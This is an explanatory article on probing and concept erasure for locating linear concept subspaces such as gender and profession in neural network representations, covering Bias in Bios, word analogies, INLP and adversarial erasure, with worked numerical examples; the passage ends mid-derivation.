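# Probing and concept erasure as ways to find linear concept subspaces in neural networks

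## Concepts, representation spaces and subspaces

Probing and concept erasure are two families of methods for locating a human concept, such as a word's part of speech or the gender of the person a text describes, inside a neural network. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. The numbers are unlabeled, so a reader can't tell by looking which ones relate to gender, or whether any single number does. Interpretability researchers want to find out because they study how networks arrive at their answers. Engineers concerned about discrimination want to remove gender or race from the numbers before another program uses them to sort job applicants.

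Researchers probe for a concept by training a simple classifier to predict it from the numbers in a network's representation. In concept erasure, they edit those numbers until such a classifier fails. With either method, they may conclude that the concept lies in a particular *linear subspace*, which is roughly a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart. However, the two methods can identify different subspaces for the same concept in the same network.

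### Activations and labels

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the numbers that a layer produces are its *activations*. If there are D of them, the activations for one input form a vector x = (x₁, …, x_D), which is a point in a D-dimensional space called the layer's *representation space*. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 language model that is still a standard test subject in this literature, D is 768. BERT produces one vector for each word or piece of a word, so researchers who need a single vector for a whole text often use the vector for a special marker at the start of the text.

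A *concept* here is a variable with a set of possible labels, one of which people can attach to each input. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept more formally as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. People choose the labels. For example, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give the number of a verb three labels: singular, plural and not applicable. "Walks" is singular, but "walked" can be singular or plural depending on the sentence, so somebody has to decide how to tag it. Any subspace researchers then find is for the concept as they tagged it.

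Researchers in this area often use the *Bias in Bios* data set, which will serve as a running example. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English texts that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. It contains 397,340 short biographies covering 28 occupations. In their invented example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse who graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The first sentence supplies the occupation label and is then removed, so a classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest. The gender label comes from pronouns and has only two values, which leaves out people who fit neither, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge.

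So each biography carries two concepts, gender with 2 labels and profession with 28. Each concept shows up in more than one or two words. When the same researchers deleted first names and words like "she" and "his", and balanced the sample so that chance accuracy was 50%, two types of classifier still predicted gender with 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy. The remaining clues included words such as "husband" and "mother". Gender and profession are also correlated, since only 14.6% of surgeons in the test data are women. Knowing that a biography describes a surgeon therefore gives some information about the person's likely gender.

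### Directions, subspaces and averages

Two dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and four biographies landed at these (invented) points:

| Gender | Profession | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| woman | surgeon | (4, 3) |
| woman | nurse | (2, 1) |
| man | surgeon | (2, 3) |
| man | nurse | (0, 1) |

A *direction* is a vector with its length ignored, so (1, 0) and (2, 0) count as the same direction. In the table, going from a man to a woman in the same profession always adds (2, 0), and going from a nurse to a surgeon of the same gender always adds (2, 2). Gender therefore runs along the direction (1, 0) and profession along (1, 1). Neither concept corresponds to a single activation of its own, because the first activation changes with both. The two directions meet at 45 degrees rather than at a right angle.

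The *span* of some vectors is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling them and adding the results. The span of (1, 0) is the horizontal line through the origin. The span of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the whole plane, since any point (p, q) equals (p − q) times (1, 0) plus q times (1, 1). A *linear subspace* is the span of some set of vectors, and it always passes through the origin. Its *dimension* is the smallest number of vectors that span it, so a line has dimension 1, a plane has dimension 2, and the full representation space has dimension D. A *concept subspace* is a linear subspace proposed as the part of the representation space that encodes a concept.

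Researchers need a few averages to find such a subspace from data. The *mean* of the four points, written μ or E[X], is (2, 2). The mean for women is (3, 2) and the mean for men is (1, 2), so the difference between the class means is (2, 0), which equals the gender step.

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over all data points, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. The covariance matrix, Σ_XX = E[(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ], contains the covariance of every pair of activations. For the four biographies, it has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The diagonal entries, 2 and 1, are the variances of the two activations (how widely each spreads), and the off-diagonal 1 is positive because the activations tend to rise together.

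*Cross-covariance* does the same job between activations and labels. To turn labels into numbers, one gives each class its own column, with a 1 for inputs in the class and a 0 for the others. The entry of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ for activation i and class j is the covariance of the two. This looks abstract, but there is a simple way to read it, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, write out in the course of a proof:

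Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) × (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

The cross-covariance for a class is the class's mean minus the overall mean, multiplied by the fraction of examples in that class. For women that gives ½ × ((3, 2) − (2, 2)) = (½, 0), and for men (−½, 0). If every class had the same mean, all the entries would be zero. Cross-covariance therefore measures only differences between class means, not other differences between the classes, such as how spread out they are.

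### Projection

A *projection* is a linear map that sends every point in the space to a point in a subspace and leaves points already in that subspace unchanged. Its matrix P therefore satisfies P² = P, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

The familiar kind is the *orthogonal projection*, which drops each point onto the subspace at a right angle. For the horizontal line, P has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it sends the woman surgeon from (4, 3) to (4, 0) and removes (0, 3). Every vector is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) uses this split to describe removing gender from a word's vector, where the part at right angles is kept and the rest is discarded. This means applying I − P instead of P, where I is the identity matrix,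 which leaves every vector unchanged. The matrix of an orthogonal projection is always symmetric. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) points out that the projection sends each vector to the *nearest* point of the subspace.

An *oblique projection* also moves points onto the subspace, but in a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. For example, if we project onto the horizontal line along (1, 1), the point for the woman surgeon moves from (4, 3) to (1, 0), since we subtract (1, 1) three times to reach the line. The projection matrix P has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). It still satisfies P² = P but is no longer symmetric.

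An orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point on the line, but an oblique projection can separate concepts that the orthogonal one mixes. Under the orthogonal projection, the biography of the woman surgeon lands at 4, those of the woman nurse and the man surgeon both land at 2, and that of the man nurse lands at 0. The two at 2 coincide, despite their different genders, because horizontal position depends on both gender and profession. The oblique projection moves points along the profession direction, (1, 1), which removes profession and leaves gender, so both women land at 1 and both men at −1. Since both projections are onto the same line, specifying a projection requires giving the direction in which points move as well as the subspace.

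### Classifiers and the score for knowing nothing

A *linear classifier* computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and uses the resulting score to choose a class. With two classes, it needs only one score, w·x + b, whose sign determines the class. Weights of (1, −1) and a constant of 0 give both women in the table a score of 1 and both men a score of −1, so the rule "positive means woman" classifies all four correctly. With 28 professions, the classifier computes 28 scores, written together as Wx + b, and picks the profession with the highest score. *Linear* means that the classifier can only weight and add activations, so it cannot use, for instance, the product of two activations.

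An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless we know what a classifier could score by ignoring its input. The best it could do is always guess the most common label, and the accuracy of doing so is called the *majority-class baseline*. In the biographies, the most common profession is professor, with 118,400 of the 397,340 texts, so always answering "professor" is right about 30% of the time. Among the surgeons in the test data, a program that has learned nothing can be right 85.4% of the time by always answering "man".

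Naowarat and colleagues ran linear classifiers on BERT's vectors for these biographies. The classifiers predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy against a baseline of 53.5%, and profession with 74.7% accuracy against a baseline of 30.0%. Both accuracies are about 45 points above their baselines, even though the raw figures suggest that BERT represents gender far better than profession. Comparing these margins is still rough, because picking among 28 labels is harder than picking between 2, and Naowarat and colleagues warn that subtracting a baseline does not fully correct for this. The results do show that both concepts are present in BERT's vectors in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Concept erasure aims for the opposite state, called *linear guardedness*, in which no linear predictor can beat a constant guess.

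### The linear subspace hypothesis

Those classifiers could use all 768 dimensions. The *linear subspace hypothesis* is the much stronger idea that all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace and the rest of the representation space holds none of it. Guerner and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with a language model continuing "The kids". In their two-dimensional picture, the vertical coordinate encodes whether the verb is singular or plural, and the horizontal coordinate encodes which verb it is. Setting every vertical coordinate to zero would leave the model able to distinguish "walk" from "go", but not "walk" from "walks".

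Vargas and Cotterell named the hypothesis. They had noticed it as an unstated assumption in a method that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016 for removing gender bias from word vectors, and they saw no reason in advance why something as complex as gender bias should lie along a line or a plane. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the idea extends to any concept. It is appealing partly because linear subspaces are easy to compute with and picture, which Guerner and colleagues say in defence of using them.

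There is also some evidence that concepts occupy linear subspaces. Vargas and Cotterell extended the 2016 method to remove curved as well as flat structure. They tried five kinds of curvature and found that the extended method did about as well as the linear version on their tests of bias. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word vectors. This does not show that it captures all of the bias, and the test covered only one concept, in an older type of model that gives each word the same vector whatever the sentence around it.

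Taken literally, the hypothesis is also too easy to satisfy, because the full representation space is a linear subspace of itself and contains all the information about gender in the representations. The claim is only interesting when the subspace is small, and then one has to say which small subspace is the right one. The definition does not stop someone from proposing the vertical line in the four-biography example as the gender subspace, even though the heights there (3, 1, 3, 1) follow profession and contain no information about gender.

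Researchers need a criterion for deciding whether a subspace is the right one for a concept. Probing tests whether a classifier can predict the concept's labels from the subspace, and erasure tests whether removing the subspace stops a classifier from predicting them.

Probing a subspace and erasing it can give different results, so Naowarat and colleagues judge a proposed subspace by two broader properties, for which they also define four numerical measures. *Containment* means that the subspace holds all the information about the concept. A gender subspace does well if a classifier can predict gender from it but not from the rest of the representation. *Disentanglement* means that the subspace holds no information about other concepts. The same subspace does well if a classifier cannot predict profession from it, and if removing it leaves profession as easy to predict as before. The full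 representation space satisfies containment but fails disentanglement completely, because erasing it would remove all information about profession along with gender.

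## The decodability view: a concept lies where its labels can be read

On one view, a subspace is the right one for a concept if a classifier given only that subspace can predict the concept's labels. The usual measure is *decodability*, which is how far the classifier beats the majority-class baseline. Naowarat and colleagues find this view in studies of word analogies and in probing studies. Both look for the directions that best separate a concept's labels, though often without saying that those directions define a subspace.

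### Word analogies

A *word embedding* gives each word in a vocabulary a single vector, learned from a large amount of text. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) proposed that each relationship between words, such as male to female, has its own *offset*, the vector you add to the first word of a pair to reach the second. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

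Some invented vectors show how this works. Suppose "man" is at (4, 1), "woman" at (4, 3), "king" at (8, 1) and "queen" at (9, 3). Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives the offset (0, 2), and adding it to "king" gives (8, 3). No word sits exactly there, so the method looks for the word with the highest *cosine similarity* to the landing point:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

This equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Queen" scores 0.999, "man" 0.994, "king" 0.973 and "woman" 0.960, so the answer is "queen".

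If every male–female pair had the same offset, the span of that offset would be a one-dimensional gender subspace. Here the second coordinate is 1 for both male words and 3 for both female words, so a cut-off at 2 recovers the labels. Real offsets differ somewhat from pair to pair. In this example, "queen" minus "king" is (1, 2), while the other pair's offset is (0, 2). Their average, (0.5, 2), equals the mean of the female words, (6.5, 3), minus the mean of the male words, (6, 1), because the average of paired differences always equals the difference of the averages. The vector between two class means is called the *mean-difference direction*. Bolukbasi's debiasing method of 2016 removed a gender direction of a similar kind.

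Mikolov and colleagues (2013) used word vectors to answer questions about grammatical relations, and got 39.6% right with the best vectors. Guessing would succeed a small fraction of a percent of the time, because the program had to choose from tens of thousands of words. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports scores of roughly 40% to 75% for later models on a newer test of 19,544 questions.

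### What the analogy scores measure

Those scores depend on excluding the three input words as possible answers, as most studies do. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words, the word nearest to the resulting vector was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second word of the first pair ("woman") in another 5%. The offset was usually too short to bring the starting vector closer to another word than to the starting word itself.

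With the ban in place, the method can succeed just because the right answer is the starting word's nearest neighbour. Linzen tested this with a baseline that ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour. In one set of embeddings, the offset method averaged 60% and the baseline about 24%. But the baseline reached 70% on plurals, because "bananas" is close to "banana" whatever the offset is. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% of the plurals right.

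Linzen also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. No single offset could work perfectly for the cities, because adding it to Chicago and to Springfield would give exactly Illinois both times only if the two cities had the same vector.

In a harder test, with 98,000 questions on 40 relations, Rogers and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the words in a question got farther apart. They pointed out that the ban makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. For example, if a question asks what sugar is to, as snow is to white, the answer is "white", which the ban excludes.

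This is good evidence against using an analogy score to measure how consistent the offsets are, but weaker evidence against the offsets themselves, because the offset method still beat Linzen's baselines in every category. Rogers and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Drozd and others in which a method trained on labelled examples recovered some relations that the offset method had missed. This suggests that the vectors contained information about those relations, but that a single pair of words was not enough to locate it reliably.

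### Why offsets arise at all

Later theory tried to explain why there should be any regular offsets. It starts from *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Suppose an embedding reproduces these values exactly, so that w_i · w_j = PMI(i, j). Then for any context word c,

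(w_king − w_queen) · w_c = log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)]

Suppose the ratio on the right is the same for "man" and "woman" as for "king" and "queen", for every c. Then the offset from "queen" to "king" and the offset from "woman" to "man" have the same inner product with every word vector. If the word vectors span the space, the two offsets must be equal.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives conditions under which one offset fits a whole set of word pairs. One condition is that every pair has the same co-occurrence score, which real text is unlikely to meet exactly. *Analogies Explained* (2019) covers the approximate case and derives explicit error terms.

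These results did not explain why the ratios match. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation using a model in which each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. With the attributes "female" and "royal", "man" is (−1, −1), "woman" is (+1, −1), "king" is (−1, +1) and "queen" is (+1, +1). The analogy already holds for these lists, since king − man + woman = (+1, +1), which is the list for "queen".

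Their main assumption is that each attribute affects a word's context independently of the others. How often two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The whole table of PMI values therefore has rank at most d + 1, however many words it covers, and the word vectors take the form

w_i = u₀ + α_i1 u₁ + … + α_id u_d

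where α_ik is word i's value for attribute k. Each attribute gets a direction of its own, u_k, and any analogy that holds for the attribute lists also holds for the vectors.

The structure is fairly robust to noise and missing data. In simulations with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and kept only 15% of the possible words, and analogies still worked well. In data from Wikipedia, they also set to zero the co-occurrences of the pairs that illustrate a relation, such as king and queen, and accuracy barely fell. The model also accounts for this, because the gender direction comes mostly from how "king" and "queen" co-occur with all the other words. With 12 attributes, there are 4,096 possible words and almost 17 million entries in the table, and the deleted pairs account for only 4,096 of those entries.

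The model gives a reasonable explanation of why some concepts have a direction, but it applies to concepts that resemble independent attributes, not to relations like city to state. Korchinski and colleagues add that words with several meanings, such as "bank", complicate the explanation, as do attributes that form a hierarchy. The model also covers only word embeddings. In BERT, the vector for "bank" changes with the sentence, and researchers usually look for concepts by training on many labelled examples.

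### Training a probe

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes the usual *probe* as a lightweight classifier or regressor trained on frozen activations, which means that the network under study does not change. To probe BERT for profession, a researcher runs each biography through BERT, stores the resulting 768 numbers with the profession label, and then works only with the stored data.

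The commonest probe is *multinomial logistic regression*, a linear classifier that converts its score for each label j, w_j · x + b_j, into a probability:

p(j | x) = exp(w_j · x + b_j) / Σ_k exp(w_k · x + b_k)

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on biographies not used in training and compares it with the majority-class baseline.

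The trained weights also define a subspace, the span of the vectors w_j. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the part of an activation vector x at right angles to the subspace contributes nothing to Wx, because its product with every row is zero. With 28 professions, one could discard at least 740 of the 768 dimensions without changing any score. Naowarat and colleagues use *retention* to mean the accuracy of a classifier working from inside the subspace. Probing tends to find subspaces with high retention because they contain everything the probe used.

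In fact, 27 dimensions are enough for 28 professions, because only the differences between rows of W matter. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores for an input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gender has two labels, so there is only one difference, a vector called the *reading direction*. It was (1, −1) in the four-biography example.

Another classifier, *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), makes the choice of direction more explicit. It assumes that each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. It finds directions along which the class means are far apart relative to the spread within each class. These directions are eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹Σ_b, where Σ is the covariance within classes and Σ_b is the covariance between class means.

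Along (1, 0), the women in the four biographies are at 4 and 2, and the men are at 2 and 0. The variance between the class means and the variance within each class are both 1, so their ratio is 1. Along (1, −1), both women are at 1 and both men are at −1. The variance between the means is still 1, but the variance within each class is 0, so the ratio is infinite. LDA chooses (1, −1) because the differences between surgeons and nurses cancel along it.

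### Fewer dimensions than labels

A concept may need even fewer dimensions than this counting suggests. For instance, a concept might have three labels whose examples sit at −1, 0 and 1 along a single direction. If t is the position along that direction, a linear probe can give the three labels the scores −t − ½, 0 and t − ½. Each score is highest at its own label's examples, so the probe gets all three right from one dimension, although the general limit for three labels is two. One can check whether fewer dimensions are enough by constraining W to be the product of a matrix with k columns and a matrix with k rows, then lowering k until accuracy drops. The second matrix maps each activation vector to k numbers, and the first maps those numbers to label scores.

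Naowarat and colleagues credit Evan Hernandez and Jacob Andreas's *The low-dimensional linear geometry of contextualized word representations* (2021) with showing that some linguistic concepts with fixed label sets can be decoded from a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are labels. This matters for the decodability view because high accuracy from a few dimensions shows roughly where the information is, rather than only that it is somewhere among all 768.

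### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe is itself trained, so with enough capacity and enough labelled words, it could learn which words are nouns from the words' identities alone. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence of how the network represents nouns. Lee and Kondor raise this problem for probes flexible enough to approximate any function.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in 2019 called the *control task*. Suppose the real task is to predict parts of speech. The control task uses as many labels as there are parts of speech, but assigns them to words at random. Each word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so every "dog" might be a 3, and every "run" and every "cat" a 7. These labels are unrelated to language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which number.

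A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 94% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 3 points. The 97% is weak evidence that the representation makes parts of speech easy to read, because the probe could have memorised them just as it memorised the random labels. A linear probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, which is stronger evidence.

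The selectivity check gives researchers a reason to prefer simple probes, and it addresses the concern about memorisation fairly well. It doesn't rule out other shortcuts. For example, a gender probe could get its accuracy from information about profession and still look selective.

### Why linear readout works in transformers

It is a little surprising that linear probes work so well, because neural networks contain many nonlinear steps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) traces their success to the architecture of the *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models. The paper considers transformers that predict the next word or word piece, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector. The model finally multiplies this vector by an *unembedding* matrix to get one score for each item in its vocabulary. Attention also multiplies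 the information it moves between positions in the text by matrices. These parts of the network therefore read the vector linearly, as a linear probe does.

Their theorem concerns a feature that occurs in many contexts and that some linear readout can recover. "France" is such a feature if the model represents it both for the word itself and for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Write h(c) for the activation vector in context c and w for the weights of the readout. If two contexts have the same feature value, the readout must give w · h(c₁) = w · h(c₂), and hence

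w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0

The two activation vectors must have the same component along w, but they can differ in any direction perpendicular to it. The feature information this readout uses therefore lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

The proof is short because its assumption, that the feature is linearly readable, is already close to its conclusion, that the feature has a fixed subspace. We can't use the proof to determine which human concepts meet that assumption. It might hold for gender but not for sarcasm.

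An experiment by Saurez and colleagues gives some idea of what happens without a linear readout. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 (clock arithmetic with 97 hours) and replaced its final linear step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. That is well above the roughly 1% expected from guessing, but the probe still missed most of what the model had encoded. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. So a nonlinear readout allows linear structure but does not require it, as the theory predicts.

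Saurez and colleagues also find directions without labelled examples, using only the names of the classes. They ran names such as "France" through a model, subtracted the average over all the class names, and used the results to classify descriptions that never mention the name. In LLaMA3-8B, a language model from Meta, this method correctly classified 84% of descriptions of animals and 52% of sentences expressing emotions. Each task had six classes, so chance accuracy was 17%. The figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the attention head (one of the many parallel units that carry out attention) that did best on each task. They still suggest that a word and a paraphrase of it share a direction, at least for concrete concepts.

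### Carrying probes from one model to another

Two networks can produce the same outputs with entirely different internal activations, and decodability would be a poor guide to where concepts lie if it differed between them. Lee and Kondor show that it doesn't differ at the last layer. If two models give identical scores for every input through a linear final step, and neither has redundant dimensions there, then one model's final activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, plus a constant shift if the final step includes one. Any label that can be read linearly from one model's final activations can therefore be read linearly from the other's.

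A linear probe survives such a change. If the new activations are h′ = Ah, then

w · h = (A⁻ᵀw) · h′

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The weights change and the score of every input stays the same. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes has to survive all changes of this kind and also has to stay simple (in the sense of having finitely many adjustable coefficients), it must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

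They then ask what two models must have in common for a set of probes to transfer. The weights of several probes form the rows of a matrix W. If a direction v satisfies Wv = 0, moving an activation vector along v changes no probe's score. The *probe-visible quotient* treats two activation vectors as the same if they differ only by such a direction. In the four-biography example, with the single gender probe (1, −1), the woman surgeon at (4, 3) and the woman nurse at (2, 1) differ by (2, 2). The probe scores that difference as 0, so the two women are the same point in the quotient.

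If the probe banks of two models can express the same set of scoring rules over the same inputs, their quotients match exactly, even if the rest of the models' activations have nothing in common. On the decodability view, the quotient is therefore close to a shared concept space that doesn't depend on either model's hidden coordinates.

Real models only approximate this. Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and transferred them to Mistral-7B. They aligned the two quotients on unlabeled texts and used no labels from Mistral for training. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (random guessing gives 0.5). The control is a model with random weights.

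| Concept | Original probe on Qwen | Transferred to Mistral | Transferred to random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Probes for sentiment transfer almost perfectly, but probes for jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) lose most of their advantage over guessing. Lee and Kondor call this partial portability and advise checking a transferred probe before relying on it.

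The quotient is also limited to what its probes cover. When Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of a smaller bank of probes, a privacy probe transferred to Mistral through the quotient scored 0.677, compared with 0.929 when they aligned the full activations. The information was available in Mistral, but mostly in directions the bank didn't cover.

### What decodability leaves open

The strongest version of the decodability view makes the falsifiable claim that a concept has a small subspace from which a simple classifier can predict the concept's labels on new data about as well as it could from the whole representation.

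The decodability test doesn't single out one subspace. Suppose a layer stores gender twice, with women at (1, 1) and men at (−1, −1). A probe restricted to either activation predicts gender perfectly, so both activations' axes pass the test, though neither contains all the gender information. A subspace can also pass while containing a lot of information about other concepts, such as profession.

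The test also doesn't show that the network itself reads the concept from the subspace. Saurez and colleagues' argument comes closest to showing this, because it starts from linear steps inside the model. But a probe is an extra readout trained on the researcher's labels, and the model may use a different one. To find out whether the probe's subspace captures everything about gender, researchers have to delete that subspace and check whether gender can still be predicted.

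## The removal view: a concept lies in what must be deleted to hide it

On the removal view, a subspace holds a concept only if a classifier can't predict the concept from what remains after the subspace is deleted. In the layer that stored gender twice, with women at (1, 1) and men at (−1, −1), each axis passed the reading test but fails this one, because deleting either axis leaves the other, from which a classifier can still predict gender perfectly. The diagonal line through (1, 1) passes, because deleting it moves both women and men to the origin.

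Removing gender from job applicants' vectors requires this stricter test, because the program that ranks the applicants can learn from whatever clues remain. Successful erasure establishes that no classifier of a given kind can find the concept, whereas a successful probe establishes only that one classifier can. *LEACE* also argues that a network cannot use a concept if its activations contain no information about it. If no classifier in some family can predict gender from a layer, the later layers cannot use gender either, provided the family is expressive enough to match what those layers compute.

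The removal view requires an edit to hide the concept while doing as little other damage as possible. Without the second requirement, replacing every vector with zero would be enough, since that hides everything. Researchers have proposed a series of methods for this, most of which fix a specific failure in an earlier one.

### A gender direction from ten word pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings trained on Google News articles. The title is an analogy that those embeddings produced. They started from ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. The offsets of the pairs weren't parallel, partly because words have several senses ("man" can also be a verb), so they looked for the direction that the offsets had most in common. This is the first *principal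 component*, the unit vector g that makes the following sum as large as possible, where d_i is the offset of pair i:

(g · d₁)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

It accounted for far more of the variance in the offsets than any other component, and they treated its span as the gender subspace.

For each word that ought to be neutral, the method subtracts the part along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

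If g is (1, 0) and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), the subtraction gives (0, 0.8) and the rescaling gives (0, 1). Words like "queen" and "mother" keep their gender. Dictionary definitions helped Bolukbasi and colleagues compile 218 such words, and a linear classifier they trained expanded the list to 6,449 words out of 3 million. A final step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

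Crowd workers rated 19% of 150 automatically generated she–he analogies as stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The embeddings also remained useful. Their score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0, and their scores on two word-similarity tests changed by less than half a point.

The method is almost certain to succeed by its own measure of direct bias, which is a word's component along g, because it sets that component to zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that this measure didn't capture all bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", although neither sport is gendered by definition, and they calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They called this indirect bias and reported that the example improved after the edit, but they had no ground truth for measuring the effect in general.

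### Recovering the gender

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the edited vectors still revealed gender. They left out inherently gendered words, took the words that had leaned most strongly towards "he" or "she" in the original embeddings, and tried to sort those words into the same two groups using their edited vectors. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, a 2018 method for training new embeddings that is designed to confine gender to the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

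| Test | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering 1,000 words without labels | Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering 1,000 words without labels | GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier tested on 4,000 new words | Bolukbasi and colleagues | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier tested on 4,000 new words | GN-GloVe | 98.65% | 96.53% |

They argue that this happens because most words keep their similarity to one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also closer to "she" before the deletion. The gender direction indicates a word's gender associations well, but deleting it leaves the other signs of those associations in place.

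The classifier in the table can draw curved boundaries, so its success doesn't by itself show that a *linear* classifier could recover gender. But the clustering method, k-means, assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which draws a flat boundary between them. A linear rule therefore sorted 92.5% of those 1,000 words correctly after the supposed removal.

### Iterative nullspace projection

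Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing directions by hand and learned them from labelled data instead. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the current vectors. For a concept with two labels, this gives a reading direction w.
2. Project every vector x onto the classifier's *nullspace*, the set of vectors whose product with w is zero. The new vector is x − w (w · x) / (w · w).

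The first classifier is now useless, but a new one may still predict the concept from the information that remains, so the process repeats until no new classifier beats the majority-class baseline. Each deleted direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. For a two-label concept, n rounds delete at most n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe word embeddings. A linear classifier distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Deleting ten learned directions left 54.4% accuracy, while deleting the offsets of Bolukbasi's ten hand-picked word pairs left 80.7%. Both edits deleted the same number of directions, so the difference comes from which ones they deleted. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds, but INLP is only designed to stop linear classifiers.

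The biographies are a more practical test, because a program that classifies them by profession can treat women and men differently. The *true positive rate* for women nurses is the fraction of them that the program correctly labels as nurses. The gap for each profession is the rate for women minus the rate for men, and the root mean square of the gaps summarises all 28 professions in one number. With BERT's vectors, INLP reduced this number from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy on profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

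That took 300 rounds, which can delete up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The four invented biographies show how INLP can delete too much. The gender probe's direction there was (1, −1), and projecting it out gives these points:

| Biography | Original | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman surgeon | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 0) |
| Man surgeon | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) |
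| Woman nurse | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Man nurse | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

After one round, the women are still farther along the diagonal on average, and a cut-off at 3 classifies three of the four correctly. The second round deletes the diagonal, which removes profession along with gender. Deleting only (1, 0) would have been enough, because the remaining heights vary with profession and not gender.

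### Erasure as a game

INLP deletes whatever the current classifier used, without considering what the next classifier could do. In their 2022 paper, Ravfogel and colleagues instead treat erasure as a game between a linear predictor and a projection:

min_θ max_P Σ_n ℓ(y_n, θ · P x_n)

Here x_n is an activation vector, y_n is its label, θ is the predictor's weights, and ℓ is a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. P is an orthogonal projection that deletes k dimensions. The optimization chooses θ to minimize the total loss and P to maximize it. INLP optimizes only θ and then deletes the direction θ defines.

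When the predictor is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution. Let the rows of X be the activation vectors with the mean subtracted, and let y contain the labels, also with their mean subtracted. The best regression weights satisfy

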